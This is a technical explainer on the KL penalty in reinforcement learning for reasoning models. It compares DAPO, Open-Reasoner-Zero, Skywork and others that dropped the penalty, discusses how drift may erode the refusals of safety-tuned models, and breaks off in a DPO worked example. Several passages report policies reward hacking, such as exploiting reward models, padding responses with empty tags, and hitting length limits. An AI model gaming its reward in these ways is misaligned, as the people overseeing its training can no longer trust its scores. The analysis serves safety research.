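# Removing the KL penalty in reasoning reinforcement learning, and what drift does to safety training

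## The KL penalty, the reference model and reasoning training

In reinforcement learning on language models, a KL penalty is a term in the training objective that discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of that training. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers at OpenAI used the penalty in 2019, when they first tuned language models on human preferences with reinforcement learning, and most later work of that kind kept it. In 2025, several open recipes for reasoning models, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, removed it.

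Whether removing the KL penalty matters for safety depends a good deal on the starting model. Some runs start from a base model, which has few refusals to lose, while others start from a safety-tuned model, already trained to refuse harmful requests. For a safety-tuned model, the penalty seems like a natural safeguard because it keeps the new model close to the original. How close depends on details such as which prompts the penalty covers and the direction of the KL divergence.

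### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is a distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training samples responses from the policy, scores them, and changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

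In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes a typical loop. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning (the chain of thought) inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A rule compared the final answer with the known one, or a compiler ran the code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, was given for following the format. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions, which made 512 responses. Over 10,400 steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

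DeepSeek chose rules over a learned scoring model for these tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit such models in long training runs. The KL penalty exists in large part to limit this kind of exploitation.

### Where the penalty came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came first, and it has no answer key. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on two kinds of task, continuing a story in a given style and summarizing articles. They showed people four outputs at a time, asked for the best one, and fitted a reward model to predict the choices. Then they trained the policy against that reward model, using an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), with this modified reward:

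$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\rho$ is the original language model, the reference. The logarithm is positive when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference does, which reduces the policy's reward. The coefficient β scales this penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty, none of which concerns refusals. First, it keeps the policy's outputs varied. Second, it keeps the policy close to the kind of text people had judged, which was sampled from the original model, because the reward model's scores are unreliable far from those samples. Third, it was part of the task definition in the story tasks, because the labelers judged only style and the experimenters relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The idea of the penalty came from earlier work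 by Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

The strength of the penalty was already hard to set. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, so for some experiments the OpenAI team adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target, 6 nats for one style task and 10 for the other. (Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the second of the original reasons as the main one, that a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The argument for removing the penalty starts from the point that a program that checks a sum leaves fewer errors to exploit.

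### The divergence and the optimum

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over responses, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't a true distance, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. Lambert concedes this to a viewer in *Q&A 2*, a set of corrections to his course on post-training.

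KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The penalty uses the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over responses sampled from the policy and becomes large when the policy favours a response that is improbable under the reference. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over responses sampled from the reference and becomes large when the policy no longer produces some of them. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples minimizes a forward KL, with the examples in place of the reference.

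The full objective is the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \, r(x,y) \; - \; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

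$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. We can prove that this policy is optimal by substituting the formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\star)$ for each prompt. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals $\pi_\star$. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this optimum the reward-tilted reference. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats the same calculation as Bayesian inference, with the reference as a prior that the reward updates. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of responses, also starts from this formula.

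A small β restrains the optimal policy little. Suppose the reference model answers a maths prompt correctly with probability 0.12, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The optimal policy's odds of answering correctly are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). At β = 1 that factor is about 2.7, and the optimal policy answers correctly with probability 0.27. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is 0.9997.

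The same numbers give the price of certainty. A policy that always answers correctly, and otherwise keeps the reference's relative preferences among correct answers, sits log(1/0.12) = 2.12 nats from the reference. At β = 1 that would cost 2.12 units of reward to gain 0.88, a bad bargain. At β = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, the charge is about 0.002 of reward. (The forward KL for this policy is infinite, because the reference still gives wrong answers a probability of 0.88 and the policy gives them none.)

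So at the strengths common in reasoning training, the KL penalty barely opposes learning to answer correctly, but it can still discourage changes that don't increase reward. For any β above zero, however small, two responses with equal reward have the same relative probabilities at the optimum as they had in the reference model. With β = 0, the policy can shift probability from one to the other without affecting the objective.

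### The GRPO loss, term by term

Most open reasoning recipes build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it: it samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and uses the group's average as the yardstick. The quantity it maximizes, for one question, is

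$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \Big\{ \min\big[\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big] - \beta\, k_{i,t} \Big\}$$

and the loss is the same thing with its sign reversed. The parts are these:

- $L_i$ is the length of the $i$-th response in tokens, so the inner sum is an average over tokens.
- $A_i$, the advantage, is the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, and every token in a response gets the same value.
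- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the policy now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the response. The clip acts on this ratio.
- $k_{i,t}$ is the estimated KL divergence from the reference at that token, and β its price.

In *DeepSeekMath* the group had 64 responses and β was 0.04. A year later DeepSeek had cut β to a fortieth of that.

The estimate is necessary because nobody can sum over every possible response. Instead the training code looks only at the tokens that the policy actually sampled. Writing $r$ for the reference's probability of a token divided by the policy's, GRPO computes

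$$k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

This formula comes from Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*. The obvious estimate, $k_1 = -\log r$, is right on average but very noisy. It is negative for about half of the samples, while the true divergence is never negative. Adding $r - 1$, which averages to zero, gives $k_3$, which is much less noisy and never negative. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, $k_1$ is 0.69 and $k_3$ is 0.19. With the probabilities swapped, $k_1$ is −0.69 and $k_3$ is 0.31. In Schulman's test on two very similar normal distributions, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true divergence, against 1.42 times for $k_3$.

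### In the reward or in the loss

In RLHF, PPO applies the KL penalty through the reward. It subtracts β times $k_1$ from each token's reward, adds the reward model's score at the end of the response, and computes advantages from the combined total. GRPO instead subtracts the KL term directly in the loss, as in the formula above. *DeepSeekMath* explains that this keeps the advantage calculation simple.

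The two are not interchangeable. Training follows the gradient of a term, the direction in which the weights must change to reduce it, and an estimate can have the right average value but the wrong gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, attribute the problem to a habit of choosing the formula for how accurately it estimates the KL value, even though GRPO uses it as a loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the gradient for each combination and then used each one to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small open models, on competition maths.

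| Estimate | Placed in the reward | Placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Correct gradient on average; stable (the PPO style) | Gradient averages to zero; unstable in many runs |
| $k_3$ | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse | Wrong gradient, yet stable (the GRPO style) |

The setup in the top right cell, with $k_1$ in the loss, can mislead anyone auditing a run. They would see a positive β in the configuration file and a KL curve in the logs, but on average the term doesn't pull the policy towards the reference and only adds noise. When those runs stayed stable, they performed much like runs with β = 0.

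GRPO's own combination does pull the model towards the reference, but differently from its written objective. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient for each token is that of the forward KL. They also found that it performed somewhat worse than $k_1$ in the reward. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, moving the penalty to the reward improved scores by an average of 6% (relative) on maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not included. Llama gained more on maths than on the science questions. Both models are small and none of the tests concerned safety, so the results are better evidence about what "a KL penalty" means in a given codebase than about which version better protects refusals.

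GRPO also differs from the worked example in averaging the KL penalty over tokens. The 2.12 nats in the example are a sum over the whole response. If the solution runs to 1,000 tokens, GRPO logs an average of about 0.002 nats per token, which is a thousand times smaller and can't be compared directly with a sequence-level figure. Dividing by length shrinks the gradient of the reward term too, so the penalty is no weaker relative to the reward. But each token of a long response counts for less than each token of a short one, in both the reward and the penalty. Because of this weighting, the rescaled rewards and the altered gradient, the tilted-reference formula gives only a rough idea of where a GRPO run with a given β will settle.

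### Clipping is a different restraint

The clip in the GRPO formula, which comes from PPO, also limits change, but it does so relative to the previous version of the policy, which generated the current batch of responses. The ratio $\rho$ compares the policy with that version and doesn't involve the reference model, so the clip is not a substitute for the KL penalty, though people sometimes take it for one.

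With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token in a good response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises to 1.2 times the old value, and a token in a bad response stops once its probability falls to 0.8 times the old value. For the next batch, the current policy becomes the new "old" policy, and the limits are measured from there. Clipping therefore slows drift but doesn't limit the total. A token whose probability rose by the full factor of 1.2 in ten successive batches would go from 0.1 to 0.62 without ever crossing the limit.

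Often the clip doesn't even slow the drift. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that many language-model runs take a single gradient step per batch. The policy is then identical to its previous version when the update is made, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect. That leaves the KL penalty, if there is one, as the only explicit restraint. DAPO, however, takes 16 steps per batch, and Tülu 3, another open recipe, took 4 for its smaller models and 1 for its largest. In the first reinforcement learning stage of the final DeepSeek-R1 model, ε was 10, which lets a token's probability grow to 11 times its previous value within a batch before the clip applies.

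### Which prompts, and which reference

The KL penalty in the objective above is averaged over prompts drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, and training code computes it only on the prompts in the batch. If these are all maths and programming questions, the penalty doesn't measure how the policy's responses to harmful requests change. Suppose the reference refuses some dangerous request 99 times in 100, and the trained policy always complies. On that prompt, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at least log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats, more than twice the divergence from becoming certain on the maths question, but the penalty doesn't include it. The penalty might still help indirectly, since the same weights produce both kinds of answer and restraining them on maths may restrain them elsewhere. The formula doesn't guarantee this effect, so it has to be tested by experiment.

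The other condition is that the reference model must already have the behaviour to be preserved, because the penalty pulls towards whatever the reference does. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes this point about a method whose target is a frozen reference tilted by reward, which can only preserve or reweight behaviour that the reference already has. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning, so its penalty had no trained refusals to preserve. For the final DeepSeek-R1 model, DeepSeek instead added safety training with a separate reward model, which was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe and applied in the last 400 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage.

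## Why DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and others removed the penalty

DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty when it trained R1, but it withheld many of the details needed to repeat the work. Within a few months, several groups had published their own open recipes. Some matched DeepSeek's maths scores, and many removed the penalty by setting β to 0. The groups gave four reasons: a reasoning model has to move a long way from its starting point anyway, a program that checks answers doesn't make the errors a reward model does, the penalty lowers scores, and the reference model uses memory and time.

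The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Some groups compared runs with and without the penalty, while others cited another group's comparison. Nearly all of them measured little besides maths scores.

### A reasoning model diverges anyway

ByteDance and Tsinghua University released *DAPO* (2025), a modified GRPO with open code and 17,000 maths problems, after their first plain GRPO run reached only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. With all their changes, the team reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

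DAPO justifies removing the KL penalty in one paragraph. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it began. A model learning to write long chains of thought, however, can diverge a great deal from its initial version, so the paper considers the restriction unnecessary.

That is thin as an argument. A policy that can move far doesn't necessarily have to, and the paragraph gives no sign of what holding it back would cost. The results table doesn't fill the gap. It adds one change at a time to plain GRPO:

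| Change added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leave cut-off responses out of the loss | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Drop questions the policy always or never gets right | 50 |

None of these rows removes the KL penalty, so none of the 20 points counts as evidence for removing it.

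A stronger version of the argument rests on the fact that KL divergence adds up over tokens. Suppose a trained policy differs from its reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token. Over a 10,000-token solution, that comes to 500 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer if right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The earlier worked example, in which certainty about a maths answer reduced the reward by only 0.002, covered just the change in how often the model is right. It left out the penalty for changing how the model writes over thousands of tokens. If the model has to write differently to get the right answer, even a small β can make that harder to learn.

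This version of the argument supports using a smaller β at least as well as it supports removing the penalty. At β = 0.00001, the penalty for the same 500 nats would be 0.005.

### A checker has no training data to stray from

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a more careful reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, published in the same week as DAPO. The penalty keeps the policy close to the text on which a reward model is reliable, but a rule that compares an answer with the known one is equally reliable on any text. They argued that removing the reward model therefore removes the concern about distribution shift. They set β = 0 throughout their work on Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a corrected form of GRPO. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also ties the KL term to learned reward models and drops it for tasks with checkable answers.

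The argument is sound, but it covers only one of OpenAI's three original reasons for the penalty. It leaves out the variety of the outputs and the qualities that the reward doesn't measure. A maths checker measures even less than OpenAI's labelers did, because it checks only the final answer. A policy could change its language, tone or willingness to help with a crime without losing any reward.

Models can also exploit checkers, especially once a recipe adds rewards for format or length. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small video models to describe what they observed before answering a spatial question. Some responses left out the observation and still earned the format reward. When the researchers added a reward for length, the models padded some responses with extra empty tags. Training included a very small KL penalty,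 which didn't prevent this.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem without a penalty. One experiment ignored responses that hit the length limit, so the policy lost nothing by hitting it. The policy then hit the limit more and more often. Accuracy rose among the responses it finished but fell overall, which the report describes as an apparent case of reward hacking.

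Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that the reward should be as simple as possible: 1 for an exact match, 0 for anything else, and nothing for format. Their preliminary experiments had suggested that complicated rewards left room for hacking. The case for dropping the penalty is therefore strongest when the reward only checks whether the answer is right, and it weakens with each added term.

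### Scores with and without the penalty

Hu and colleagues, at StepFun and Tsinghua University, ran the comparison that DAPO lacks. Their recipe applies PPO directly to Qwen2.5 base models, using tens of thousands of maths and reasoning problems. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's run from the same base model, and needed about a tenth of the training steps. Because the two recipes differ in algorithm, data and reward, that result shows only that a run can succeed without the penalty.

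Hu and colleagues' ablation on their 7-billion-parameter model comes closer to isolating the penalty's effect. They trained with KL in the loss, with KL in the reward, and with neither. The run with neither had the best average score across two maths tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its responses grew the longest. Both forms of the penalty slowed training, and Hu and colleagues add that dropping them leaves fewer settings to tune. They present the comparison as training curves, without stating final accuracies or coefficients in the text, so readers can't tell how much better the run without KL did.

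The growth in response length is weak evidence of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO discourages long wrong answers less per token because it divides each response's loss by its length. It discourages each token of a 10,000-token wrong answer a tenth as strongly as each token of a 1,000-token one, so wrong answers tend to lengthen whether or not the extra text is useful. They found the same division in every popular open PPO implementation they examined. A KL penalty that slows the growth of responses may therefore prevent some padding as well as some reasoning.

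Hu and colleagues repeated the test on a Llama-3.1 instruct model that had been further fine-tuned on long reasoning examples. Training without KL in the loss again gave the most stable run and the best final performance. They report that a KL penalty in the reward had noticeably hurt the model's reasoning in early experiments. The Llama test deserves more attention because Meta had trained its Llama instruct models to refuse harmful requests, but the paper contains no safety tests.

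The Skywork team's ablation is the most informative because it shows the penalty's effect on both the policy and the score. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and trained it for one stage with β = 0.001, using the $k_3$ estimate in the loss. They then ran a second stage twice from that checkpoint, once with the same β and once with β = 0. With the penalty on, the policy's divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero, and its AIME 2024 score hardly improved further. The team set β = 0 in every stage for the models it released.

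A divergence that falls to zero means that the policy was undoing what it had learned in the first stage, which seems odd if the reward still favored what it had learned. A change in the length limit may explain part of it. Skywork's first stages normally capped responses at 8,000 tokens and gave cut-off responses no reward, which taught the policy to be brief. In one of the team's runs, average length on AIME fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. The second stage doubled the cap, so brevity did less to increase the reward, and the penalty could pull the policy back towards the original model's longer responses with little opposition from the reward. The team didn't test this explanation. It also kept the original model as the reference in both stages. Resetting the reference between stages, as the later ProRL recipe does, would have made the penalty pull towards the first-stage checkpoint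 instead.

The best source of measurements on text models is *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), a method that trains a model to choose among several styles of reasoning. Removing the KL penalty raised the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA by 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The curves with the penalty stayed below those without it throughout training. These differences are modest, since AIME has only 30 questions a year and one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score on that test.

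Some of this drop in scores may come from the form of the penalty. Skywork used $k_3$ in the loss, as is usual with GRPO, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward gave better scores at the same β. However, Hu and colleagues tried both placements and preferred neither. A conventional, fixed penalty usually seems to lower a small reasoning model's maths scores by a few points.

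### Runs that did worse without it

Liao and colleagues, by contrast, report that training easily collapsed with β = 0. They were training Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about distances, directions and object sizes in videos of rooms. Setting β to 0.0001 was enough to prevent the collapse, and they kept that value for their main runs. Their 2-billion-parameter model improved from 23.3% to 35.4% on a benchmark of such questions.

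Their evidence for the collapse is two curves of the format reward, which they used only when the prompt asked for tagged reasoning. They trained their best model with plain prompts and no format reward, so it has no such curve. They suggest that the problem may be specific to spatial questions, and nothing in the other studies contradicts this. Hu and colleagues trained models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without a KL penalty and report steady improvement at every size.

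It is surprising that such a small coefficient could rescue a run, because at β = 0.0001 a policy 100 nats from its reference loses only 0.01 of reward. One possible explanation is that $k_3$ has no upper limit. If the policy samples a token to which it gives one ten-thousandth of the reference's probability, $k_3$ for that token is about 9,990, and the penalty is about 1 even at this β. The penalty would then have almost no effect in ordinary training but a large effect when the policy produces text to which it gives far less probability than the reference does. Liao and colleagues don't test this explanation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same property as a cause of unstable training and uses a corrected estimate.

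Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, asked directly whether removing the penalty has unintended consequences. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that reads images, on about 20,000 problems, and tested it on two sets of visual maths questions:

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
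| GRPO with a penalty that weakens on hard problems | 66.1 | 40.1 |

Without the penalty, the model learned faster and reached higher scores, as in the other studies. But its MathVista score began to fall later in training, while the run with the penalty kept improving slowly. The model trained with the penalty also did consistently better on general benchmarks, which test a broader range of questions about images. Hong and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, saying that as the policy moved away from the reference, it lost knowledge that the maths reward did not protect. They chart the general results but don't state the size of the gap in the text.

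The last row complicates the case for removal. Hong and colleagues kept the full penalty on wrong answers and easy problems, and relaxed it on correct answers to problems the policy usually got wrong. This scored higher on maths than both alternatives. Zhang et al., in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, also report a method that keeps a KL term and scores up to 6 points above DAPO on AIME, though it also changes the clipping and updates the reference. The ablations in favour of β = 0 mostly compare it with a uniform penalty against a frozen reference, which is a weak baseline.

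Training without a penalty doesn't always cause forgetting. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, up from 83.3% for its base model. On a harder version of the test, it rose from 55.1% to 74.4%, above the 69.2% of Qwen's own instruct model. Base models are poor at following a question-and-answer format, so some of that rise may come from learning to answer in the right format. Hong and colleagues started with a finished instruct model, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started with a base model that had little fine-tuned behavior to lose. Hong and colleagues' setup is therefore the closer comparison for a safety-tuned model, even though they measured general ability and not refusals.

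### Memory and time

A KL penalty requires the reference model's probability for every token in every response, so that model has to stay in memory and process each batch. For small teams, this can be reason enough to drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and maths reasoning, dropped it because the policy and the reference together didn't fit on the two H100 processors available.

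On hardware with more memory, dropping the reference model is a relatively modest saving. A frozen 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The policy takes several times as much during training, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for every weight. Hu and colleagues list wasted computation among their reasons for dropping the reference, but they still train a second full-size network, which PPO uses to predict rewards.

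The reference model also needs less compute than the policy, because it reads finished responses, whereas the policy has to write them one token at a time. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that writing responses took 33 of the 48 GPU-hours in the first 200 steps of a GRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model with the KL penalty on. The paper's own method adds another reading pass over every response, much like the reference model's. The total still fell slightly, to 47 GPU-hours, because the method also produced shorter responses, which saved more GPU time than the extra pass added.

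Some runs can keep the reference model with almost no extra memory. Liao and colleagues trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Switching off the added weights restores the starting model, so a second copy isn't needed.

### Who keeps the penalty now

By May 2025 researchers were already divided over the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo as further recipes without it, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL as recipes that kept it and reported substantial improvements. Hong and colleagues describe two compromises for training image-and-text models. MM-Eureka leaves the penalty out of a first stage of general reasoning and adds it in a second stage on a particular domain, while OThink-MR1 strengthens it as training goes on.

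By 2026, narrow reasoning papers could set β = 0 with little justification. *Learning When to Think* (August 2026) removes the penalty, citing DAPO and claiming that the penalty becomes unnecessary and can be harmful in long reasoning runs. In its paragraph on the penalty, DAPO claims only that it is unnecessary. The evidence of harm comes from other groups' ablations and concerns maths scores.

Han and colleagues, by contrast, kept a KL penalty with β = 0.001 in all their PPO and GRPO runs, on four small models, and still recorded large gains in maths. So a penalty of that size doesn't stop a model from learning to reason, at least over 500 training steps. Skywork's trouble with the penalty began in a second stage of training, after the policy had already moved away from the reference model.

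DeepSeek, whose first reasoning models the open recipes set out to reproduce, still had a KL term in the training objective for DeepSeek-V3.2 in late 2025, but varied its strength by domain. Its engineers report that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in some, such as mathematics. This agrees with the open groups' findings on mathematics, the domain most of them had studied.

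DeepSeek-V3.2 also differs from those recipes in what it trains on. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single reinforcement learning stage to avoid the forgetting that occurs when one stage follows another. Rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model scores the general ones, so the original argument for the penalty still applies to the general part. A lab with such a mixture can relax the penalty on maths more safely than a lab training only on maths, because other prompts in the same run directly reward good behaviour.

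### Copying the settings to an instruct model

The recipes that made β = 0 popular have a starting point in common, and so do several of those that kept some penalty.

| Recipe | Starting model | β in the main runs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, base | 0 | Competition maths |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B, base | 0 | Maths, science, general knowledge |
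| Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 0 | Maths |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for the ablations | 0 | Maths, programming |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, 2B and 7B | 0.0001 | Spatial questions about video |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | Varies with difficulty | Visual maths, general image questions |
| Han and colleagues | Two Qwen3 base models, two small instruct models | 0.001 | Maths, logic |

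None of the listed tests involves harmful requests. That omission is reasonable for the first three recipes, because they started from base models, which had no safety training to preserve, and were used to study how reasoning develops.

Liu and colleagues found, however, that Qwen2.5 base models answer questions like chat models even without a prompt template, and they suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in pretraining. Such a base model may have picked up some habits of a finished assistant, possibly including a few refusals. The three papers don't examine whether this happened, or whether any such habits survived reinforcement learning.

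The four reasons for removing the penalty need reassessing when the starting model is safety-tuned. The memory saving is the same. The argument about checkers still holds for the maths reward, but the model now has valuable behaviours that the checker doesn't test. The claim that a reasoning model must diverge is weaker, because an instruct model already answers in the right form and may already reason at length, so it needs to change less. Removing the penalty probably still improves scores. Judging by the studies that give figures, the gain is roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points on small models, but removal does worse than a well-designed selective penalty.

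Without the KL penalty, the instruct model's training no longer favours the policy closest to the reference model among those that earn the same reward. In a maths-only run, the penalty was never applied to responses to harmful requests, so removing it can affect refusals only through the weights that maths answers and refusals share.

Anyone who copies one of these recipes also copies its other settings, which differ in how much they limit drift. DAPO clips policy updates but raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Open-Reasoner-Zero lists a clipping value of 0.2 but takes only one policy step per batch, so the limit never applies. It also uses no bonus for keeping outputs varied. If someone applies that recipe to an instruct model, only the low learning rate and the choice of when to stop training limit drift.

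## How DPO ties a model to its reference and its data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate KL penalty. The reference model is part of its loss, so developers can't drop it by setting one coefficient to zero. They often use DPO for the preference and safety training that comes before reasoning training, as Meta did for Llama 3. DPO can still weaken the refusals of a model that already refuses harmful requests. Its loss measures changes against the reference only on the responses in its dataset, and in one set of experiments, DPO training meant to strengthen refusals more than halved them.

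### From the optimum to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the tilted-reference formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. DPO runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy $\pi_\star$ would be optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

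The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute.

DPO describes the preference data with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Under this model, a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term in each reward cancels.

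The last step puts the trainable policy in place of $\pi_\star$ and makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Let $h_\theta(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response, meaning the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It measures how much probability the response has gained or lost since the reference. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

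averaged over the pairs in the dataset. This needs no reward model and no sampling during training. The difference in square brackets is the margin.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that β sets the penalty on divergence in the original objective but scales the margin in the DPO loss. To match a 90% preference, the policy needs a margin of 2.2/β, which is 2.2 nats at β = 1 and 22 nats at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore allows more movement, as it does in reinforcement learning. At β = 0, GRPO can still learn from its reward, but the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy, so the model learns nothing.

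Most datasets record one judgment per pair, so the loss is computed as if the preference were 100%. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

### One pair with numbers

Suppose the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred response is a particular refusal, and the rejected response is a particular harmful answer. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and β is 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and real responses of any length have far smaller probabilities.)

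| Policy | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A | 0.03 | 0.004 | 1.32 | 0.629 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | 0.585 |

Policy A makes the changes a developer would hope for, raising the refusal to 1.5 times its original probability and lowering the harmful answer to 0.4 times its own. The margin is therefore log 1.5 − log 0.4 = 1.32, and the loss is −log σ(0.132) = 0.629.

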